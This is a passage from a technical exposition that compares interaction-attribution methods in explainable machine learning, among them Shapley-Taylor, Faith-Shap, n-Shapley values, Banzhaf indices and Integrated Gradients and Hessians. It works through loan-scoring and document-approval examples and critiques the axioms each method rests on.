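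The baseline test is the most restrictive of the four axioms. For example, a method could give single features their Shapley values and all larger groups zero, so that the applicant gets 14 points for income, 15 for credit history and 0 for the pair. This method satisfies the other three axioms but fails the baseline test. If the model were just x₁²x₂, the method would give income 6 points, although income makes no difference to that model for someone with no credit history.

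We could instead require that a group gets zero if its features cannot change the output while every other feature keeps its *actual* value. The same proof, with the input and the baseline exchanged, then leads to a different unique method. It gives the applicant 20 points for income (79 − 59), 21 for credit history (79 − 58) and −12 for the pair, because the first two scores both include the 12 joint points. These scores also add up to 29. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls the 8 and 9 pure effects, which measure a feature when all others are absent, and the 20 and 21 full effects, which measure it when all others are present. An applicant who wants to know how many points she would lose without her income needs the full effect, 20. So the axioms of Theorem 1 are modest only if we have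 already decided to measure each group with all other features absent.

### Older versions of the decomposition

Game theorists knew this decomposition, the weighted sum of unanimity games from Shapley's proof, long before anyone applied it to machine learning. According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), John Harsanyi gave the weights an economic meaning in 1959. He returned to them in a better-known paper, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). He treated each weight as a dividend that a group of players earns and distributes among its members. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally. The 8, 9 and 12 of the loan model are its Harsanyi dividends.

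Lundstrom and Razaviyayn name the Harsanyi dividend as the main precursor of their synergy function, which they call new because it applies to functions of continuous inputs and not only to games. It may be new to game theory, but other fields already had the continuous version under another name. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces the "anchored decomposition" back at least to the mathematician Ilya Sobol' in 1969 and mentions that chemists call it cut-HDMR. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) gives the same alternating sum for continuous functions with baseline zero and proves by induction that the decomposition is unique. Theorem 1's contribution is a derivation from axioms about explanations.

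### Too many groups to report

Even people who accept the synergies as the full account of a model will disagree about attributions. A set of n features has 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. That makes 4 for the loan model, 1,024 for a model with ten features and more than a billion for one with thirty. Fumagalli and colleagues remark that so many separate contributions are difficult to interpret. They also take a lot of computation, since finding the synergy of a group of s features requires 2ˢ outputs of the model.

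A readable explanation therefore stops at some order k, usually small. With ten features and k = 2, 968 larger groups have no score of their own. To satisfy completeness, a method must assign their synergies to the groups it does report. Theorem 1 doesn't determine how to assign them, because it only covers methods that report every group.

For smaller k, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a different version of the baseline test. If a model is a pure interaction of at most k features, the method must not give any of the score to smaller groups of those features. The test doesn't cover pure interactions of more than k features. Attribution is the case k = 1, where the test applies only to single features. These contain no smaller groups, so the test rules nothing out and doesn't determine how to divide the 12 joint points.

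A lot can depend on these leftover synergies. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" about 0.81, compared with a baseline of about 0.54. The word "but" has a negative effect on its own. Its Shapley value is positive because it includes a share of the word's interactions with other words, and the scores of order 2 show that the interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" are strongly positive. Someone who saw only the single-word synergies would think that "but" lowered the rating.

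### The same model from another baseline

Theorem 1 gives one account for each baseline, and the accounts can differ a great deal. Take the model x₁x₂ at the input (2, 2). With baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 unless both features are present, when it is 4. The pair therefore has a synergy of 4 and neither feature has any effect alone. With baseline (1, 1), the output starts at 1, rises to 2 with either feature and reaches 4 with both. Each feature now has an effect of 2 − 1 = 1, and the pair has a synergy of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Both accounts are correct, because x₁x₂ can also be written as

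1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

The loan score changes in a similar way. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns 10,000 dollars above the minimum, has two years of credit history and scores 62. The synergies are then 10 for income, 4 for history and 3 for the pair, instead of 8, 9 and 12. Income now has a larger effect than history, even before the joint points are divided.

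A developer can change the baseline without noticing. Developers often subtract the average from every feature before training a model. A baseline of all zeros then represents the average applicant instead of an applicant with the minimum income and no credit history.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge this dependence. They assume that the user has picked a baseline that represents absence for the model, and they concede that these methods may be ill-suited to a model without one. Choosing a baseline is a separate problem. But even with a good baseline, the synergies describe how the model's output changes between the baseline and the input, so calling them the interactions the model "really" contains would be misleading.

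If a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most m features, no group of more than m features has a synergy, whatever the baseline. The model 4x₁ + 3x₂ therefore never has an interaction. But whether a smaller group has a synergy can depend on the baseline. In the model x₁x₂x₃, no pair has a synergy with the baseline (0, 0, 0), while every pair has one with (1, 1, 1).

Numerical analysts face the same dependence when they approximate a function of many variables by keeping only the terms for small groups. Gao and Hesthaven (2010) report in *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* that the accuracy depends sensitively on the baseline, which they call the anchor point. If we drop the pair's term from x₁x₂ at (2, 2), where the correct value is 4, baseline (0, 0) gives an estimate of 0 and baseline (1, 1) gives 3. Baseline (1, 1) is the better choice for this approximation,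 but not necessarily for explanation, because a baseline that makes the interactions small need not represent absence well.

### Averaging over data

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) treats a feature as absent by averaging the model's output over the values the feature takes in the data, so it doesn't require picking a single baseline. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* describes functional ANOVA as the best-known decomposition of this kind and notes that many others are possible.

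Statisticians developed the functional ANOVA decomposition to find the sources of variation in a function's output. When the features are independent, the terms for different groups are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has mean 1 and variance 1, the variance of x₁x₂ is 3. The terms for x₁, x₂ and the pair each contribute 1. The synergies from baseline (0, 0) would attribute all of the variance to the pair.

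Fumagalli and colleagues show that the synergies and functional ANOVA come from the same Möbius transform and differ only in v(S), the rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent. They distinguish marginal averaging, which draws the absent features' values from the data regardless of the present features, from conditional averaging, which draws them only from cases that match the present features. The Shapley value variant that gave a score to an unused feature also used conditional averaging.

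Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 1, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Applying their formulas to x₁x₂ at (2, 2) gives the last two rows of this table:

| How features are made absent | Both absent | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

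Every row adds up to 4, but the interaction ranges from 4 to −0.5. Theorem 1 doesn't determine which row to use. It gives a unique split for each baseline, and it doesn't apply to the averages because their scores add up to the difference from an average output, not from the output at one baseline.

If the features were independent, the last two rows would match the row for baseline (1, 1). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature separately, a baseline at the mean gives the same result as averaging. The loan model isn't linear in income because it contains x₁², and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average unless income never varies.

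The marginal version's scores are averages of the synergies over baselines drawn at random from the data, because the Möbius transform is linear. A feature that the model ignores has no synergy under any baseline, so it still gets zero. The drawback is that mixing the applicant's values with someone else's can create inputs that hardly ever occur, where the model's output may mean little.

The conditional version keeps to realistic inputs, but its interactions can come from the data rather than the model. For the model x₁ + x₂, with the same data and input, it gives each feature 1.5 and the pair −1, even though the model only adds its inputs. The −1 arises because each feature's value carries information about the other, so the single scores overlap. Fumagalli and colleagues also fitted a model to data with four features, of which only the first three affected the target. When the correlation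 between the features was 0.9, the conditional version gave all four equally high individual scores. The baseline scores did not change with the correlation. The conditional scores could still suit someone who wants to predict the model's output from a few known features.

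## Sharing out interactions that exceed the size limit

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe each interaction method of order k by how it assigns synergies of more than k features to smaller groups. This makes it easier to compare methods whose formulas look very different.

Many of these are binary-feature methods, which evaluate the model only at inputs where each feature has either its actual or its baseline value. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant supplies proof of income, proof of identity and a guarantor. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 if the applicant supplies that item and 0 if not. The model is then x₁x₂x₃, where an output of 1 means approval. With baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The whole rise is the synergy of the three features, because the output stays at 0 if the applicant supplies only one or two of the items.

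With k = 2, a method has to report this as three scores for single features and three for pairs. By symmetry, the single features all get the same score a, and the pairs all get the same score b. Completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1, so choosing a determines b.

Other models reduce to cases like this one, because linearity lets us share out each synergy separately and add up the results. Under the null feature axiom, a synergy can go only to subgroups of its own group, and under symmetry, subgroups of the same size get equal shares. So a rule only has to specify how much of a synergy of s features goes to each subgroup of t features.

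### Giving everything to the largest groups

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) set a = 0 in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They introduce the interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure interaction gives nothing to any smaller subgroup with fewer than k features. A synergy of at most k features then stays with its own group. A larger synergy, of s features, can only go to subgroups of exactly k features. There are C(s, k) ways to choose k features from s, so each subgroup gets a share of 1/C(s, k). In the approval model, each pair gets 1/3.

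The Shapley-Taylor index is the only method that satisfies the axioms of interaction distribution, completeness, linearity, null feature and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such methods top-distributing, because they assign every synergy among more than k features to groups of size k, the largest allowed.

The index also has a formula based on the order in which one switches the features on. For two groups S and T with no features in common, write

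δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(T ∪ W),

where the sum runs over all subgroups W of S. This is the joint effect of S when the features in T are already present. For a pair it is v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), and when T is empty it is the synergy of S. With n features, the Shapley-Taylor scores are

- δ_S(∅), if S has fewer than k features;
- (k/n) Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), if S has exactly k features, where the sum runs over all groups T that share no feature with S.

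The second line averages over random orders, where T is the set of features that come before every member of S. If the applicant supplies proof of income first, the pair of identity and guarantor gets the full 1, because neither has any effect without the other, and the other two pairs get 0. Each pair comes last in a third of the orders, so each again gets 1/3. When k = 1, the formula is the Shapley value.

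Dhamdhere and his co-authors wanted the score of a small group to measure only that group's interaction. They admit that the scores for groups of size k are an exception because they mix interactions of size k with larger ones. Raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

### Applying the Shapley value repeatedly

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn develop another rule, Recursive Shapley, that also gives part of the interaction to single features. It applies the Shapley value twice, which is possible because a feature's Shapley value is itself a function of the input. In the approval model, each feature's Shapley value is x₁x₂x₃/3, and the second application divides each of these thirds into three ninths. A single feature's score is the share of its own Shapley value that the second application assigns back to it, which is 1/9. A pair's score is the sum of the shares assigned from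 each member's Shapley value to the other member, which is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9.

For any order k, a subgroup T gets the fraction N/sᵏ of a synergy of s features, where N is the number of sequences of length k that use every member of T and no other feature. Equivalently, T's share is the probability that k random draws from the s features, with replacement, include every member of T and no other feature.

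The rule breaks the baseline test for interactions, which requires that a pure interaction of at most k features add nothing to the scores of smaller groups. (The printed test applies to every T ⊆ S, which includes S itself and would leave the interaction with no score anywhere. It should read "T a proper subset of S".) In the earlier loan model, income's Shapley value is the function 4x₁ + x₁²x₂/2. Applying the Shapley value to this function gives 8 + 3 = 11 points to income and 3 to credit history. Applying it to history's Shapley value, 3x₂ + x₁²x₂/2, gives 3 to income and 12 to history. Recursive Shapley therefore scores income at 11, history at 12 and the pair at 6. The term x₁²x₂ is a pure interaction of two features and the method scores pairs, so the single features should get none of its 12 points, but they get half.

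Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented version fixes this by first giving each synergy of at most k features to its own group, then applying the recursive rule only to the rest. The loan model's scores become 8, 9 and 12. The approval model's scores don't change, because its only synergy involves more than k features.

When the size limit k is 2, Recursive Shapley gives single features a combined 1/s of any synergy among s > 2 features, which is a third of a three-way synergy and a tenth of a ten-way one. Shapley-Taylor gives single features none of it, so the two methods differ most when a synergy is just over the limit.

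Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Recursive Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity and distributes synergies by this rule. This result identifies the method but gives little reason to use it, because the second condition is the rule itself.

### Scores that do not add up

An older approach measures each group's joint effect in many contexts without requiring the scores to add up to anything. Dhamdhere and his co-authors credit Owen with the version for pairs, from 1972. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe how Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999 as the Shapley interaction index,

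I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · δ_S(T),

where the sum again runs over all groups T that share no feature with S. For single features this is the Shapley value.

Grabisch and Roubens use a recursive axiom to derive scores for groups of features from the scores for single features. Under this axiom, a pair's score is one feature's score when the other is always present, minus its score when the other is always absent. In the approval model, if proof of identity is always present, approval requires both proof of income and a guarantor, so proof of income has a Shapley value of 1/2. If proof of identity is always absent, that value is 0. The pair therefore scores 1/2, as do the other two pairs. Each single feature keeps its Shapley value of 1/3, so the six scores add up to 2.5, although the output rises by only 1.

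In the loan model, the index gives 14 to income, 15 to history and 12 to the pair. These scores add up to 41 instead of 29 because the income and history scores already include the 12 joint points. In general, a subgroup of t features gets 1/(s − t + 1) of a synergy among s features.

The Banzhaf interaction index also satisfies the recursive axiom, but it starts from a different score for single features. It gives every context T the same weight, 1/2^(n − |S|), as if a fair coin toss decided whether each feature outside S was present. A subgroup of t features then gets (1/2)^(s − t) of a synergy of s features. In the approval model, each single feature gets 1/4 and each pair gets 1/2, for a total of 2.25.

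The Banzhaf index satisfies generalised 2-efficiency instead of completeness. This axiom requires a merged feature's score to equal the sum of the scores of the two features it replaces, and the same must hold for the scores of larger groups containing them. Suppose the lender starts accepting a single document as proof of both income and identity. The model becomes a product of two features, and the document's Banzhaf score is 1/2, the sum of the 1/4 scores of the two separate proofs. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of the two separate proofs add up to 2/3. Someone who doesn't want scores to depend on how the lender splits information into columns might therefore prefer the Banzhaf index, even though it fails completeness for single features too.

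### Two ways to restore the total

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the largest size and correct the scores of smaller groups. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n stands for the order that is k here. With k = 2, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of its members. A single feature in the approval model belongs to two pairs, so its score becomes

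1/3 − (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = −1/6.

The total is then 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 1.

For a general order, the score of S is

Σ Bⱼ Σ I(S ∪ K),

where j runs from 0 to k − |S| and K runs over all groups of j features outside S. The weights Bⱼ are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. Bordt and von Luxburg show that these are the weights that make the scores add up correctly. They define the method by this formula rather than by a set of axioms.

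Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that it gives the best additive approximation to the model's outputs under suitable weights. For larger k, their Faith-Shap method looks for scores such that, for every group S, adding up the scores of S and its subgroups comes close to v(S). It minimises

Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all subgroups of S with at most k features) ]²,

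where the sum runs over all groups except the empty and the full one. For those two groups, the scores must reproduce the output exactly, which guarantees completeness. The weights μ(S) are proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among all methods that come from a weighted fit of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, null feature and completeness.

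In the approval model, the weights for groups of one and two features are equal, and the correct output for all of these groups is 0. The scores predict an output of a for one feature and 2a + b for two. Since 3a + 3b = 1, we can replace b with 1/3 − a, so the prediction for two features is a + 1/3. The best fit therefore minimises

a² + (a + 1/3)².

The sum of squared errors is smallest at a = −1/6, which gives b = 1/2. The predictions are wrong by 1/6 for every group of one or two features. Shapley-Taylor's scores predict the outputs for single features exactly but are wrong by 1/3 for each pair, so their sum of squared errors is twice as large.

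The general solution, with m(R) for the synergy of R at the input, is

m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · [|S| / (k + |S|)] · C(k, |S|) · Σ [ C(|R| − 1, k) / C(|R| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] · m(R),

where R runs over all groups of more than k features that contain S.

Fitting can also reduce computing time. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model outputs they needed to estimate the pair scores to a given accuracy. For a language model that classifies film reviews, with 15 words as features, Faith-Shap needed about 890 outputs, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For a model of bank-marketing data with 17 features, the figures were about 890, 7,370 and 10,420. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling orders, so the differences are partly due to the estimation techniques. The comparison also leaves out the scores for single features, which Shapley-Taylor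 computes exactly from one output per feature and one at the baseline.

### From three features to four

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give the same scores for the approval model, but they are different methods. Suppose the lender also requires a bank statement, so that the model is x₁x₂x₃x₄. With k = 2, there are four single features and six pairs, so completeness requires 4a + 6b = 1.

For Faith-Shap, the weights are 1/4 for each group of one feature, 1/8 for each group of two and 1/4 for each group of three. The scores predict outputs of a, 2a + b and 3a + 3b for these groups, where the correct output is always 0. Counting the groups of each size and replacing b with (1 − 4a)/6 gives the quantity to minimise:

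a² + (3/4)(4a/3 + 1/6)² + (a + 1/2)².

The minimum is at a = −0.2, so each pair gets 0.3. With n-Shapley values, each pair gets 1/3. Each single feature belongs to three pairs, so it gets 1/4 − (3 × 1/3)/2 = −1/4.

| Method | Three-way product: single, pair | Total | Four-way product: single, pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 1 | 0, 1/6 | 1 |
| Recursive Shapley, plain or augmented | 1/9, 2/9 | 1 | 1/16, 1/8 | 1 |
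| n-Shapley values | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 | −1/4, 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 | −1/5, 3/10 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3, 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/4, 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4, 1/2 | 2.25 | 1/8, 1/4 | 2 |

The differences grow for larger products. If the lender required ten items, the n-Shapley values of the pairs would add up to 5 and those of the single features to −4. Faith-Shap's totals would be about 2.45 and −1.45, and Shapley-Taylor's would be 1 and 0. The n-Shapley values would include large positive and negative scores that mostly cancel, even though the model's output only rises from 0 to 1.

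The methods whose scores add up to 1 all give each feature in the three-way product its Shapley value, 1/3, if we split each pair's score equally between its members. For example, Faith-Shap gives −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3. This works for any model and any order, as long as the method satisfies completeness, linearity, null feature and symmetry. Bordt and von Luxburg use this property of n-Shapley values to draw bar charts in which the coloured pieces of each feature's bar add up to its Shapley value.

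With k = 2, all of these methods except Recursive Shapley score a pair by averaging its joint effect over different contexts. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability t. In a product of s features, the pair has a joint effect only if all the others are present, so its expected joint effect is t^(s − 2). The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values average this evenly over all t from 0 to 1. The Banzhaf index uses only t = 1/2. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − t), which emphasises contexts where few other features are present, and Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), which emphasises contexts where about half are. For the four-way product, the averages of t² are respectively 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 3/10, as in the table.

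### Where the methods agree

When a model has no synergy of more than k features, Shapley-Taylor, augmented Recursive Shapley, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree because each gives every group its own synergy. With k = 2, all four assign 8 to income, 9 to history and 12 to the pair in the loan model.

When no group of more than k features has a synergy, all four methods give each group exactly its own synergy. For Shapley-Taylor and augmented Recursive Shapley, this follows directly from their rules. For n-Shapley values of order 2, half of a pair's synergy goes into each member's Shapley value, and the correction subtracts it. The Bernoulli numbers produce the same cancellation at higher orders. For Faith-Shap, the synergies of the subgroups of S always add up to v(S), so giving each group its synergy fits every output exactly, and no other scores do.

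Bordt and von Luxburg prove the result for n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. They consider generalised additive models of order k, which are sums of terms that each involve at most k features. When the value function averages over data, they require either that it ignores correlations between features or that the features are uncorrelated. Otherwise the averaging can create synergies that the model doesn't have, as it did for x₁ + x₂ with correlated features. This can't happen when the value function uses a single baseline.

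The other methods give different values, even on the loan model, which has no interactions above k = 2. Plain Recursive Shapley gives 11, 12 and 6, while the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give 14, 15 and 12.

So how much the four methods disagree depends on the synergies above k. If the only one is a three-way synergy of 0.6 points and k = 2, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ by just 0.1 points on each of the six scores involved. But many models have much more synergy above the limit. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features in the interacting groups of several kinds of classifier, weighting each group by the absolute size of its synergy, and found large differences between classifiers and datasets. A random forest that predicted people's income relied on interactions of very high order. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar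 cases, also had a lot of high-order interaction, though they tended to be less accurate than additive models, which have no interactions.

One could compute the large synergies first to see whether the choice of method matters. This takes many model evaluations, and when v(S) is an average over data, the estimates also have sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial checkerboard models, each with one known interaction. With enough samples, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-feature interaction but couldn't measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Using too few samples also produced spurious interactions among smaller groups of features.

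### The dispute over axioms

Tsai and colleagues argue that interaction distribution favours the largest groups too much. A smaller group's score depends only on the group's effect when all other features are absent, which they say leaves these scores "impoverished". The largest groups' scores then have to make up the rest of the total, so they become less informative too.

Tsai and colleagues' main example is a task for up to 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 units because its members may fail to cooperate. The payoff for a group of q ≥ 2 people is q − 0.1 × C(q, 2), and one person alone achieves 0 because nobody can do the task alone. They think a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −0.1. When interactions are limited to pairs (k = 2), Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person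 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that people help each other. For a team of five, the actual payoff is 4. The Faith-Shap scores of its members and pairs add up to about 3.8, and the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give pair scores with opposite signs because they weight contexts differently. Two people with nobody else present have a joint effect of +1.9, since neither achieves anything alone. The joint effect is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the case with nobody else present, while Faith-Shap puts less than 5% there.

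I don't think this example shows that Faith-Shap is better in general. The payoff follows a second-order formula for every group except single people, so the example suits a method that fits such formulas. Shapley-Taylor's score of 0 is also correct if we want to know what one person achieves alone. In Tsai and colleagues' other example, a family builds wind turbines. One member can run the turbine the family already owns and earn 3 units, while two members who build new ones earn only about 1.8 between them. For larger groups, each additional member adds more than the last. Shapley-Taylor gives pairs a score of −0.29 and Faith-Shap gives them 0.07. In both examples, the payoff for a single person doesn't follow the pattern for larger groups, and the methods differ in how much weight they give that exception.

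Faith-Shap can also give odd scores. In the approval model, supplying another document never hurts, but Faith-Shap gives each document a score of −1/6 when the order of the explanation, k, is 2. The score is 1/3 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 3, while Shapley-Taylor's drops from 1/3 to 0 at k = 2 and stays there. Tsai and colleagues regard this dependence on k as desirable, because the scores should suit the groups that the method reports. But someone who reads only the scores for single documents could conclude that proof of identity counts against an applicant.

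Dhamdhere et al. had already made a similar objection to the Shapley interaction index. They took the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect each feature to get 1 by itself. The index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs together get 1.5c instead of c. To restore the total, one can subtract half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. Each feature is then left with 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is larger than 6. (They print 1 − c/3 and give 3 as the value where the sign changes, but their definition gives 1 − c/6.) The scores after this subtraction are the n-Shapley values of order 2, and Faith-Shap gives the same scores, so the objection applies to both.

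One method can even report only interactions for a model where another reports none. An example is a majority vote among three people, where the output is 1 if at least two vote yes, and the vote to be explained is a unanimous yes, compared with a baseline where everyone votes no. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each person 0, so it attributes the whole output to interactions. Faith-Shap gives each person 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the votes simply added up. Two voters have a joint effect of +1 when the third votes no, because both are needed to change the result, and −1 when the third votes yes, because either one is enough. Faith-Shap weights these two cases equally, while Shapley-Taylor gives the +1 case twice the weight of the −1 case.

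Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it reasonable to attribute a majority vote entirely to interactions, and they criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving the pairs 0 and all three voters −2. Their objection to the −2 is weak, because that is the synergy of the three voters, and Shapley-Taylor gives the same value when k = 3.

Tsai and colleagues also call the recursive axiom and interaction distribution less "natural" than the basic axioms, and say that the recursive axiom mainly serves to make a method unique. This seems too harsh a judgment of the recursive axiom, which defines a pair's score as how much one feature's score changes when the other becomes available. The stronger objection is that the axiom conflicts with completeness. If single features get their Shapley values, these already add up to the whole change in output, and the recursive axiom then adds scores for pairs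 on top.

Faith-Shap also needs an extra assumption. When k is larger than 1, many methods satisfy the four basic axioms, and Tsai and colleagues narrow them down by considering only those that minimise a weighted squared error. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that this requirement, called faithfulness, determines a unique method just as interaction distribution does for Shapley-Taylor, although Tsai and colleagues don't state it as an axiom. The two resulting methods differ, so no method can satisfy both requirements along with the basic axioms. Faithfulness is useful for predicting what the model would output with some features missing. It matters less to an applicant who has supplied every document and wants to know which combinations her approval depended on.

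Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that Shapley-Taylor's emphasis on groups of size k may be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the goal.

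## Sharing out interactions by gradients

A symmetric method that uses only the actual and baseline values must divide a synergy equally among subgroups of the same size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this unsophisticated when the features play very different parts in the model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), where the output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the rise. It gives the same scores for 2⁹⁹x₁x₂, whose features are interchangeable, because the two models have the same outputs whichever features are switched on.

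Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂.

### Shares in proportion to exponents

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ. On the line from (0, 0) to (x₁, x₂), its derivative with respect to the first feature is

a(tx₁)ᵃ⁻¹(tx₂)ᵇ = a · tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ · x₁ᵃ⁻¹x₂ᵇ.

The average of tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ between t = 0 and t = 1 is 1/(a + b). Multiplying by the distance x₁ gives the first feature a score of

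[a/(a + b)] · x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ,

and the second feature gets the fraction b/(a + b). The same calculation works for any number of features. If feature i has the exponent mᵢ and the exponents add up to M, its share is mᵢ/M. This is why income gets 8 of the 12 joint points from x₁²x₂ in the loan model.

With another baseline, the rule applies to powers of each feature's distance from its baseline value. Take the earlier comparison applicant, at (1, 2), as the baseline. If u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₂ − 2, the loan model becomes

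62 + 8u + 2u² + 4v + 2uv + u²v.

Our applicant has u = 1 and v = 1. Income gets 10 points from its own terms and history gets 4. The pair's synergy of 3 points is the sum of two monomials, 2uv and u²v. Integrated Gradients splits the 2 points from 2uv equally, but gives income 2/3 of the 1 point from u²v and history 1/3. The totals are 11.67 for income and 5.33 for history. The Shapley value splits the whole synergy equally, for totals of 11.5 and 5.5.

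### From monomials to other models

Most models are not polynomials, but many are analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a Taylor series, an infinite sum of monomials. The Taylor approximation of degree l keeps only the monomials whose exponents add up to at most l. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a continuity axiom, which requires the scores for the Taylor approximations centred at the baseline to converge to the scores for the model as l grows.

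For example, the model x₁·exp(x₂) has the Taylor series

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂²/2 + x₁x₂³/6 + …

around (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), sharing each monomial by its exponents gives the two features 1.5 and 0.5 for the approximation of degree 2, 1.67 and 0.83 for degree 3, and 1.71 and 0.96 for degree 4. The limits are e − 1 ≈ 1.72 and 1, which are the Integrated Gradients scores for the model itself.

They prove in Theorem 3 that if an interaction method of any order satisfies linearity and the continuity axiom, its scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic model. By linearity, the scores for a Taylor approximation are a weighted sum of the scores for its monomials, and by continuity, the scores for the model are the limit of these sums. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only attribution method that satisfies both axioms and divides each monomial's value among its variables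 in proportion to their exponents.

The theorem reduces the choice of a method to the choice of a rule for monomials, and that rule need not be based on gradients. The Shapley value is also linear, and its scores converge whenever the model's outputs do. It shares each monomial equally among the features that appear in it, so its scores for x₁·exp(x₂) are 1.86 and 0.86.

The published argument has a gap because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the Taylor series of an analytic model converges at every input, which is false for some models. The series for 1/(1 + x²) around 0 is 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, and it diverges when x is larger than 1. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the model's output falls from 1 to 0.2, so completeness requires an attribution of −0.8 for its only feature. But the attributions for the Taylor approximations of degree 2, 4 and 6 are −4, 12 and −52. Therefore, no method that satisfies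 completeness, including Integrated Gradients, can satisfy the continuity axiom for this model. The logistic function, a common component of neural networks, has the same problem for inputs more than π from 0.

Allowing polynomial approximations other than Taylor polynomials easily closes the gap. On any bounded range of inputs, every smooth model has a sequence of polynomials whose values and derivatives converge to those of the model. If the axiom requires the scores for these polynomials to converge to the scores for the model, the scores for monomials again determine the method, and Integrated Gradients satisfies the new axiom.

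### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend the method to pairs of features. A feature's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it and find out how much of income's score depends on credit history. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. With both orders of the pair added together, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do, the score of features i and j is

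2(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

A single feature's score is the part of its own Integrated Gradients score that the second application assigns back to it.

For a monomial, each application of Integrated Gradients multiplies the output by mᵢ/M, feature i's share of the monomial's M factors. Applying it twice therefore gives each single feature mᵢ²/M² of the output and each pair 2mᵢmⱼ/M². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule to any order k by applying Integrated Gradients k times. The shares follow the same random-draw rule as in Recursive Shapley, except that the k draws are from the M factors, so a feature with a larger exponent is more likely to be drawn.

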